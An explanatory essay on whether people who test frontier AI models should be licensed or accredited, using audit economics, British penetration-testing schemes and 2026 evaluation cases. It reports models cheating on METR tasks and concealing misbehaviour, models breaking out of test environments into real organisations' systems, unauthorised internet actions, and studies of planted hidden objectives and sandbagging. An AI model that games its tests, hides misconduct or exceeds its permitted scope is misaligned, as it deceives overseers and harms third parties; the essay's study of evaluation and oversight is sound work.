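# Should people who test frontier AI systems be formally accredited?

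## What accrediting AI evaluators would mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer tests it for unsafe behaviour, weak safeguards and dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Increasingly, the developer also asks outsiders to test it. Anyone who does this work is an evaluator, and an evaluator who tries to make the model fail or misbehave, as an attacker would, is a red teamer. Outside evaluators include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, commercial firms and independent researchers. Several governments are now deciding whether these outsiders should need a licence, a certificate or some other formal recognition.

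The quality of outside evaluators' work is hard to judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing at the end of 2025 and found that methods and effort varied widely, contracts were usually confidential and custom-written, and evaluators relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of services in the wider British market for checking AI systems as "currently unclear".

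A customer who reads that an evaluator found no serious problem cannot tell whether the model is sound or the evaluator failed to test it thoroughly. Waiting does not settle the question, since a model may do no harm for a year only because nobody tried the attack that the evaluator missed. If the model does cause harm, the developer may have changed it since the test, or the fault may lie outside what the evaluator agreed to examine. Economists call such a service a credence good, because buyers have to take its quality on trust even after using it. Car repair and medical treatment are familiar examples.

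### Four kinds of scheme

People use "accreditation" loosely for any official approval of a tester. The question of whether to accredit AI evaluators covers four arrangements, which differ considerably in what they require and whom they exclude.

Registration is the least demanding option. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) defined it as a requirement to enter one's name on an official list, from which officials cannot turn anyone away. His example is the taxi driver, who displays a number in the cab so that a passenger who is robbed can trace him. The passenger cannot use the number to judge how well he drives. Either a person or a firm can be registered.

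Certification is a statement by a body that a person, product or process meets a standard. People without the certificate may still do the work. When Friedman wrote, anyone in most American states could practise as an accountant, but only someone who had passed a specific exam could use the title "certified public accountant". A testing process can also be certified, such as a method of checking an AI system for bias. The British government has compared schemes for people, processes and firms.

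Accreditation in the strict sense is one level above certification. In *What's the difference between accreditation and certification?*, JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, uses the example of a dairy farm. A certification body certifies the milk, and JASANZ accredits the certification body. In *Accreditation vs Certification*, its British counterpart, UKAS, says its role is to "check the checkers". Accreditation is given to organisations, and only for named activities. A laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens is not automatically accredited to test other samples or look for other antigens. Similarly, an AI evaluator might be accredited to test a model's hacking skills but not its knowledge of pathogens.

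Licensing is the only one of the four that makes it illegal to do the work without permission. A doctor who practises without a licence risks a fine or prison, and the authority that grants a licence can withdraw it. Licences, like registration, can apply to a person or a firm.

In practice these distinctions shift. Friedman observed that states were reserving more and more tasks for certified public accountants, which made the certificate a licence for those tasks. He expected the same drift everywhere, because members of each trade press for each further step. A voluntary certificate can also function like a licence without any change in the law if the largest customers refuse to hire anyone who lacks it.

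### Detection and reporting

Whichever form it takes, a scheme has to change what testers do, and accounting research offers a useful way of saying how. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of a financial audit as the probability, in the market's assessment, that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it. According to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, this is one of the two most cited definitions in the field. It amounts to a multiplication:

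quality = chance of finding a problem × chance of reporting it once found

Suppose a group of models contains 100 serious problems. Evaluators find 60 of them, a detection rate of 0.6, and disclose half of those, a reporting rate of 0.5. The public learns of 30 problems, or 30% of the total (0.6 × 0.5). Of the other 70, evaluators found 30 but did not disclose them, and 40 remain unfound.

Better training might raise detection to 0.8, which would increase disclosure to 40%. If detection stayed the same and reporting rose to 0.9 instead, disclosure would increase to 54%. Part of that gap arises because reporting rises by 0.4 and detection by only 0.2. If each rose by 0.2, disclosure would be 40% with better detection and 42% with better reporting. But improving detection alone can't raise disclosure above 50%, because even evaluators who found every problem would still report only half of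 them. That is below the 54% reached by evaluators who find fewer problems but report more of what they find.

Examinations and training requirements affect how well testers detect faults, as do proficiency tests, in which testers examine something whose faults the organiser already knows. Whether testers report the faults they find depends mainly on who selects them, who pays them, and what penalty they face for staying silent. Detection and reporting are partly linked, because a tester who expects trouble for reporting faults may decide not to look very hard. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which matter to a developer deciding whether to delay a release.

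DeAngelo's phrase about the market's assessment makes quality depend on what customers believe about the auditor. Accreditation could raise customers' confidence without changing the true rates of detection and reporting. Customers would then be worse off than before, because they would trust reports that had not improved.

The reporting rate is most at risk under the client-pays model, in which the organisation under test chooses and pays its tester. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out DeAngelo's account of this pressure. Auditors compete for a new client by bidding below their first-year costs. The winner expects to recover the loss in later years, when familiarity with the client's books makes the work cheaper. This gives the client leverage, because it can leave at any time and take away profits the auditor is counting on. DeAngelo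 thought the auditor's other clients would help offset this pressure, since they might leave if they learned of a cover-up. A large firm has more clients to lose, so it should be harder to pressure. Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded. They pointed out that nobody had shown the cost savings from familiarity were significant, and that the link between a firm's size and its chance of *discovering* a problem was very vague.

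An AI developer can withhold access to unreleased models as well as future fees, so even an unpaid evaluator has something to lose by offending it.

Reputation does offer some protection. *Reputation effects in the market of certifiers*, a study of the audit market around the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, found that demand fell for auditors with worse signals of quality, even though the audited companies were paying. But this depends on such signals reaching the market. Accounting scandals end in lawsuits and corrected accounts, which expose poor audits, while a poor AI evaluation may produce no such evidence.

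### The case for a licence and the case against

The standard economic argument for intervening in such a market comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). He imagined used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A seller values a car at exactly its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But the buyer cannot see a car's quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to the buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price drives out the best of the remaining cars, so the average one is still worth less to the buyer than its price. Because this is true at every price, no cars are sold.

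The same can happen in testing. A thorough evaluation takes much more of scarce specialists' time than a shallow one, but the two reports may look alike. If customers will pay only for average work, thorough firms have to do less thorough work or leave the market. Akerlof named licensing as one remedy, along with guarantees and brand names. Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) then used a formal model to show that minimum standards raise overall welfare in a number of cases, but not all.

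The argument fits AI testing imperfectly. Akerlof's buyer wants a good car but cannot recognise one, whereas a developer buying an evaluation may recognise a good one and still prefer a lenient one. The customers, insurers and officials who read the report cannot judge the work, and they are usually not the ones paying for it. Setting a minimum standard for testers' skill does little about a buyer who does not want problems found.

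A stronger argument for licensing comes from Friedman, who opposed it. If an incompetent doctor harms only his own patient, Friedman regarded that as a matter between the two of them, and a certificate gives the patient all the information he needs. But if the doctor's mistake starts an epidemic, people who never chose him fall ill, and Friedman accepted that such harm to third parties could in principle justify a licence. A missed fault in a frontier model may well harm third parties too, since the victims of a cyberattack need never have used the model used to help plan it. Telling the developer that its evaluator lacks a certificate does not protect those victims.

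Friedman nonetheless found it "difficult to see any case" in which licensing was better than certification, mainly because he thought licensing created a monopoly. Customers can turn to uncertified practitioners when certified ones charge too much, which keeps prices in check. Licensing removes that option because it bars anyone without a licence from practising.

Rottenberg (1962), in *The Economics of Occupational Licensing*, argues that required schooling, apprenticeships and examinations make a trade costlier to enter, so fewer people enter it and the price of the service rises. People already in the trade gain because the new rules usually exempt them, while for newcomers the higher price only repays what they spent on qualifying. Each generation therefore has a reason to tighten the requirements for the next. In 1909, for example, Illinois began to require new barbers to pass an examination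 after an apprenticeship or a course at barber school. By 1951 a beginner needed ten years of general schooling to enrol as a student barber, followed by nine months of instruction and an apprenticeship.

Licensing evaluators can reduce testing by reducing the number of testers. Suppose a licence raises the share of problems disclosed in each evaluation from 30% to 40%, but a shortage of licensed evaluators leaves three models in ten without any outside test. If problems are spread evenly across the models, the public hears of 28% of them, down from 30%. Friedman made the same criticism of doctors who insisted on first-rate medicine for everyone, even if that left some patients without treatment.

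Both critics also noticed that pressure on legislatures to license a trade came almost always from the trade itself and hardly ever from its customers. The AI debate partly fits this pattern. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, and a body with the power to revoke accreditation. Some of them work at METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, although authorship did not commit anyone's employer to the proposals. This is weak evidence of self-interest, because experienced testers are also best placed to see how uneven the work is, and Friedman conceded that only plumbers can judge plumbers. But it is a good reason to ask who would write the examination and whether existing firms would have to take it.

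Later theory did not settle the dispute. Leland concluded that a profession that sets its own standards is likely to set them too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the "lemons" problem is general but denied that it alone justifies a licence, since a minimum standard may or may not leave society better off. Most of this literature consists of models and anecdotes. Neither Akerlof nor Rottenberg measured whether licensed practitioners do better work, so the answer has to come from schemes that have actually run.

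### Four effects to look for

Four effects of those schemes are relevant to AI evaluators. One is on the quality of the work, especially whether testers with the credential find more than testers without it. Another is on independence, which shows in whether testers report what they find when the client would rather they did not. A scheme can improve one without improving the other. Testers who pass an examination are still paid by the client, and requiring a regulator to choose the tester does not make the tester more skilled.

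The third effect is the risk of capture, where an overseeing body serves the interests of those it oversees. Friedman cited a finding that three-quarters of American occupational licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed members of the occupation. He thought the results were plain in medicine. Many doctors fled Germany and Austria after 1933, yet the United States admitted no more foreign-trained physicians in the five years after 1933 than in the five years before, because the requirements for them had tightened. Established testing firms could similarly gain influence over a body overseeing AI evaluators. So could the developers, who are few and rich and care a great deal about how thorough the tests are.

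The last is on market concentration, the degree to which a few firms do most of the work. Fees, paperwork and insurance are a larger burden, relative to size, for a small non-profit or a lone researcher than for a large consultancy, so even a well-meant scheme can reduce the number of testers. By DeAngelo's reasoning, some concentration might be welcome, since a firm with many clients can more easily risk displeasing one of them. But where a few developers buy from a few testers, every tester depends heavily on each client, however large the firm. A regulator with only three or four licensed firms will also hesitate to take a licence away.

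## How frontier models are tested today and what limits the results

Most of the testing that a licence would govern takes place under private agreements between developers and evaluators. An evaluation METR published in June 2026 is a good example because METR was unusually open about the terms.

### One evaluation, from contract to report

OpenAI decided who would test its GPT-5.6 Sol model. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company described "inviting external experts to test our frontier models". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the large developers, also presents outside assessment as something its members arrange "where appropriate".

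METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report. METR's informal understanding was that the teams would check for confidential material and leave its conclusions alone. It says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers that the work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

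OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently with its safety restrictions removed. METR used both through an API, which let it send requests to the models without holding copies of them. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not state how long its access lasted.

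METR set the model a collection of software tasks to measure its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

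| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

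In the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes about a model, OpenAI concluded that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR made a weaker claim, saying only that Sol did not reach "Critical", the threshold above "High". A reader who saw METR's name beside OpenAI's conclusion could easily assume that METR had endorsed all of it.

Other evaluators examined other risks. OpenAI's system card lists tests by the UK AI Security Institute on alignment and by Apollo Research on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly in a test. SecureBio found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model outscored every human expert on each of its tests of biological knowledge. Because evaluators test for different risks, accreditation for specific activities would suit them better than one general certificate.

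### Skill, contracts and missing science

Some errors in such an evaluation come from a lack of skill. A careless evaluator might have missed the cheating and reported a time horizon more than twenty times METR's usual measure. Evaluators also have to draw out a model's full ability, which has become harder. OpenAI wrote in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that works as an agent needs tools, suitable software around it and enough computing time, and it will look weaker than it is if the evaluator sets these up badly. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI wants assessments to disclose all of this and the evaluator's checks on the results. An examiner could mark an evaluator's work on each of these points.

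Better-trained METR staff would have worked under the same contract, and OpenAI could still have blocked some of their conclusions, chosen another evaluator or withheld the benchmark scores.

An examiner cannot demand methods that nobody has developed yet. METR designed the time-horizon test, but its own specialists couldn't get a reliable number from it. They also had difficulty assessing the model's character. OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour and had told METR, which took this as a sign that OpenAI would catch something worse. But METR added that later models might have learned to hide their misbehaviour, and that an ordinary test before release could not rule this out. Governments are working on the underlying methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union,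 has refocused its work on the science behind evaluations, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

An examination also could not fix most of the gaps that Brundage and colleagues identify in current practice. Most outside assessments use only public information and products, so outsiders often cannot tell under what conditions a developer ran its own tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. When developers give evaluators more access, they can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. Evaluators also tend to study a model by itself, although risks can arise from a company's security, its internal use of unreleased models or the way its managers make safety decisions. A sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems.

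Evaluators who depend on developers do sometimes criticise them. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, another large developer, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed. Anthropic later signed an agreement giving METR much wider access for another investigation, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. This is one case, though, and the public hears only about the criticism that evaluators manage to publish.

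### Levels of assurance and levels of access

A reader of METR's report on Sol needs to know how far to rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express this. The higher the level, the less the auditor relies on unverified claims from the company.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system. The authors recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and cover risks across the whole company. The authors want the leading developers to reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 extend these changes, and at AAL-4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level, and the authors call for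 research and trials to make such audits possible.

The evaluation community would set up the proposed accreditation programme, with tiers of certificate and endorsements for particular specialties. An "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the American overseer of financial audit firms, would have the power to revoke accreditation, and government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards. Under a related proposal, researchers who test in good faith and follow established best practice would get some legal protection.

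If existing evaluators run the accreditation programme, they would be writing the entry requirements for their future competitors, which is the problem Rottenberg described. Government approval of the overseer's standards offers some protection, but only if officials understand the work well enough to object. Under the proposal, the number of auditors should also grow rapidly, which will be difficult if the upper tiers are hard to reach.

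They do not expect accreditation to make auditors independent, so they propose separate rules: auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contracts would stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. They also want urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One idea, published by Tech Policy Press, is for developers to pay into a common fund for assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum would start. This would make evaluators less dependent on any single client, but an industry body would still have some control over the money.

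*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) separates three aspects of access that people often conflate: how deeply an evaluator can get into the model, how much information they receive about it, and how much time they have. It then defines three access levels. At AL1, the evaluator can only send requests and read the replies, and receives minimal information. At AL2, they have partial access to the model's workings and substantial information. At AL3, they can examine the model's internals in full and receive comprehensive information. More access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability but creates more opportunities for leaks. The paper suggests that the levels could help interpret the EU code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

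By this measure, METR had more than AL1 access to Sol, because it could read the raw chain of thought and use the railfree version, but less than AL3, because it worked through an API. If every report stated the access level, readers would know how much access the evaluator had to that model. An evaluator's certificate cannot show this, because the same accredited firm might have full access to one model and almost none to the next.

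### Planted faults as an examination

A proficiency test for AI evaluators requires a model with a known fault. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators built one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.). They trained it to exploit supposed quirks in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. One supposed quirk was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. The researchers also trained the model not to disclose what it was doing.

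Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and all three found the objective. The fourth team had no training data and could only send the model requests through an API. It did not find the objective.

The experiment resembles a proficiency test, but it does not rank the teams by skill. The team that failed also had the least access, so its members may have been as able as the others. A fair examination would have to give every candidate the same access. Its results would then hold only for jobs with similar access, because an evaluator that passed with access to the model's weights might find very little through an API.

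One model is also too few for an examination. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) describes a larger set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, and to deny it when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues used the models to compare auditing tools operated by an AI agent, but an examiner could give the same models to human evaluators.

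An exam with more test models is less likely to fail a good evaluator or pass a weak one. Suppose candidates must find the fault in at least 11 of 14 models. If results on different models are independent, an evaluator who finds 80% of faults in the long run will fail about 30% of the time, and one who finds only 60% will pass about 12% of the time. With 56 models and a pass mark of 40, both error rates fall to about 5%. AuditBench would fall somewhat short of this, because its 56 models share only 14 behaviours, and a candidate who recognises a behaviour once will recognise it again. Auditing 56 models would also be a heavy burden for a small non-profit.

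The examiner should also include some models without faults, since otherwise a candidate could get full marks by declaring every model faulty. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and asked a second team to identify the underperformers, which it could not do reliably. A little further training was the most effective way to recover a sandbagging model's hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, causing false alarms.

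Planted faults may differ from those that arise by accident in ordinary training. In AuditBench, the method used to plant a behaviour made a large difference to how easily the agent found it, so an examiner could make the test easier or harder without intending to. Published faults also lose their value because candidates can practise on them, so somebody would have to keep paying for new ones.

A proficiency test doesn't assess reporting, and it measures detection when candidates are trying their hardest. An evaluator might find every planted objective in the test and then spend only two days on a paying client's model.

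### When tests reached real systems

Evaluators can cause damage themselves, as several incidents in 2026 showed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Platformer, this happened during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, so no outside evaluator was responsible for the environment.

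The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three involved an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find secret information on a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

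In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, also in a test built by Irregular. This was the earliest break-in, dating from January, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Neither Irregular's checks nor Anthropic's had caught any of the four, and Anthropic started looking only because a competitor had published an embarrassing report about itself.

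Anthropic then drew up rules for outside evaluators. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic listed what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run cyber tests in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and verify the seal before each evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision.
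- Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot finish a task often looks for other routes.
- State which systems are off limits, and phrase this as an instruction instead of a claim about the environment.
- Monitor the model continuously, and end the exercise if it goes outside the permitted scope.

These rules would have helped more in some of the year's incidents than in others. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

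| Incident | Whose test environment | How the models reached the internet | Would minimum standards have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | OpenAI's own | Through an unknown software flaw | Perhaps, if a supervised escape attempt had found the flaw first |
| Four Claude incidents | Irregular's, with Anthropic's instructions to the model | Through a connection left open by mistake | Very probably, by checking the seal |
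| Claude Mythos 5 in British government testing | The UK AI Security Institute's own | The institute had deliberately allowed it | Not by checking the seal, though live monitoring might have stopped it |

A licence for commercial evaluators would have applied only to Irregular. OpenAI was testing its own models, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body, which a licensing law might well exempt. A minimum standard for test environments would therefore have to cover anyone who runs a test, including the developer.

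An exam for individual testers would have done little even in Irregular's case. Staff at both companies would presumably have correctly answered a question about sealing off a network, but they had no routine that made somebody check the connection every time. Certifying the process, and inspecting whether people follow it, comes closer to addressing that problem.

Anthropic has in effect created a small private licensing scheme. It paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them once the new practices were in place. An evaluator that refuses the terms cannot do this work for Anthropic, even if the law allows it. The scheme was ready about a month after the first disclosure, and few legislatures could act that quickly. But Anthropic wrote the rules for tests of its own models, and it could tighten them against an evaluator it disliked. Nothing suggests that it has done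 so, and its rules are sensible.

Anthropic also changed its account of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Most readers could not have corrected the first version because Anthropic held nearly all the transcripts.

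### The dismissals at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in August in the METR report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

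About five weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) described reports that material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI spoke of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

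The researchers dispute this. According to ABC News, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and said he had received no further details. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a joint letter, the three said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter warned that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

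OpenAI has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether they broke a reasonable rule or whether OpenAI punished ordinary cooperation with an evaluator. Developers have secrets worth protecting, and METR accepts that developers should be able to review reports for confidential material. The dismissals are not evidence that OpenAI suppressed METR's findings, because METR had already published them.

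A licence for evaluators would not remove their dependence on a company's employees. Much of what an evaluator learns inside a company comes from conversations with employees, whom the company can dismiss. If employees become afraid to talk, the evaluator will find fewer problems, even if it is completely honest about those it does find, and its report may not reveal the cause.

A contract can reduce the problem. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the Claude incidents lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with the investigators. It also gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and either side can refuse an extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. A regulator that wanted better evaluations might achieve more by requiring terms like these than by examining METR's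 staff.

### Rules that evaluators have set for themselves

Evaluators have written rules for their own conduct without waiting for a regulator. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules matter commercially as well as ethically, because a developer is unlikely to give deep access to an organisation that leaks.

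Evaluators differ more on how they should be funded. METR is funded by donations, though it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it studies. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Apollo Research, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as they are in established industries, and has its own policy on conflicts. Donations avoid the most obvious pressure from clients, but they may not pay for testing on the scale governments now want, and donors can have their own interests.

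The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has tried to turn such policies into a common standard. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, its access and the openness of its reporting. The developer has to grant most of these, and a shared standard makes them easier for evaluators to request. If several respected evaluators refuse contracts that let the developer block their findings, the developer cannot simply replace one with another. This works only while the developer wants a respected evaluator's name on its report, and a firm outside the group can still accept such a contract.

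## Penetration testers in Britain: the CREST and CHECK schemes

A penetration tester attacks a client's computer systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. No existing trade is closer to AI red teaming. Testers in both fields imitate an attacker, work briefly under a contract that limits what they may touch, and write a report that few of its readers can check. British penetration testers have had formal schemes for about twenty years.

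Penetration testing is easier to judge than AI red teaming. A tester who has broken into a network can show the client a file that should have been out of reach, and the fix is often known, such as installing an update. An AI red teamer may find that a model gives dangerous help one time in fifty, and the developer may have no reliable way to stop it. Accreditation should therefore be more likely to work for penetration testers than for AI evaluators.

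Britain has two main schemes for penetration testers. CREST, a non-profit body, examines individual testers and accredits the firms they work for. Under CHECK, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves firms to test the systems of public bodies and critical infrastructure. CREST membership is a voluntary certificate, and a private company can hire any tester it likes. CHECK is closer to a licence for public-sector work, since a public body that wanted to join the government's shared network needed a CHECK test.

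### CREST's exams and membership

CREST's exams are arranged in levels, which Knowles, Baron and McGarr describe in *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment* (2015). The lowest level, Practitioner, called for an estimated 2,500 hours of experience, Registered for about 6,000 and Certified for about 10,000. Certified candidates specialise in either networks or web applications. Other exams cover long simulated attacks on banks and other critical infrastructure.

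At 1,800 working hours a year, 10,000 hours is about five and a half years. An AI evaluator who needed that much experience by the end of 2026 would have had to start in the spring of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. An AI scheme that copied these levels would have almost nobody qualified for the top ones unless it counted years spent on other kinds of testing.

CREST admits firms based on their paperwork. Its staff assess each applicant's policies, processes and procedures, then do a lighter review every year. The requirements cover how the firm operates, how it vets and trains its staff, how it approaches a test and how it protects data. Firms and registered individuals also sign codes of conduct, and clients can take a complaint to CREST if the firm does not resolve it.

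Every member pays CREST the same fee, whatever its size. Ian Glover, then CREST's president, said the founders chose a flat fee to help avoid conflicts of interest (Muncaster, 2021, *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*). A body would find it awkward to discipline a firm that supplied a tenth of its income. But a flat fee is harder for small firms to afford, so it favours big ones.

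### What CHECK requires

The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) is far more specific about the work itself. A firm needs Cyber Essentials Plus, a basic security certificate, for every system that holds information about its customers' tests. It must name one person who answers to the NCSC for the service and another who answers for its technical quality. Every tester needs government security clearance. The Cyber Scheme, one of the bodies that examine testers, states in its *CHECK Infographic 4* (2025) that an applicant also submits two recent test reports written by its proposed team leader.

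The team leader must be a permanent employee and cannot work for a second CHECK firm. Two small companies therefore can't share a team leader, which makes joining the scheme more expensive for them.

The NCSC's rules for the test and the report include these:

- The firm and the client agree on enough time for a thorough test.
- If the client asks for an unsuitable test, the firm has to explain why and suggest another. If the client insists, the report records both the advice and the client's decision.
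- If the client puts a critical component off limits, the firm looks for another way to assess it, for example by checking its version number against known flaws.
- Testers may use automated scanners, but a report that leans heavily on them without interpretation fails the standard.
- The report lists any restrictions the client imposed and any change of scope during the test.
- The tester confirms each flaw wherever possible, rates the risk, explains any reduction in its severity rating and proposes a fix that does not favour one vendor's products.

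Several of these rules limit the client's power over the report without changing who pays for it. A client can still insist on a poor test, but readers will learn that it did. METR voluntarily gave its readers similar information about its work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A CHECK firm's contract must also allow it to give the NCSC a copy of its report, and for systems below the SECRET classification the firm must submit one. For more sensitive systems, the client keeps the report and produces it on request. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) explains that officials sample this work at random through the year. This is stricter than the annual audit in 2016, when each firm sent in the two examples that best showed its technical ability.

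An official who reads a tester's report can see that it is vague or that its ratings make no sense. But the official has not tested the system, so will usually not notice a flaw that the tester missed or left out of the report. To catch such flaws, the NCSC would have to retest some of the systems, and neither its standard nor its guide for buyers mentions doing so.

The NCSC shares the results of the sampling only with the firm. It has a reason for discretion, since a penetration test report shows how to break into a client's network, and some clients were already uneasy about sharing theirs. It promises never to use the reports to "name and shame" a client. It could still publish firms' scores without naming any client, but it does not, so a buyer learns only that a firm is in the scheme.

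The NCSC is open about the limits of what CHECK membership guarantees. It tells buyers to do their own financial checks on firms and confirm testers' clearances. It has not assessed any CHECK firm's ability to analyse specialist technology, such as industrial control systems, and advises buyers who need this to verify the firm's claims.

### New titles since 2024

The British government has gradually handed the job of examining penetration testers to other bodies. GCHQ's security arm once ran its own practical exam, an "assault course", but Knowles and colleagues report that it could not meet demand. CHECK then relied on exams from CREST and smaller bodies. In November 2024 the NCSC replaced its list of approved exams with professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body.

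Team leaders had until 31 March 2025 to obtain the Council's "Principal" title or a higher one. Existing team members had until 31 March 2026 to become at least a "Practitioner", according to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*. Anyone who missed their deadline had to stop CHECK work until they obtained the required title.

Under the new system, candidates still have to pass a technical exam from CREST or The Cyber Scheme. They then show non-technical competence through an application form and either a peer interview or a written statement from an independent person. CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* says title holders also have to pass a recognised exam every three years and complete 75 hours of professional development in the same period, although the Council was still working out the details of the professional development requirement.

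Repeating the exam suits a field where techniques change quickly, and AI evaluation changes even faster. The interviews are a weaker safeguard. At The Cyber Scheme, the assessors come largely from industry, so established testers help decide who joins them. Candidates can also choose which of several licensed bodies assesses them. If those bodies depend on application fees, they have some reason to be lenient, as auditors do when clients can go elsewhere. No published evidence shows that they have been lenient. The British government is planning a profession of AI assurance, and it would also have to find its first assessors among people already doing the work.

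### What clients received

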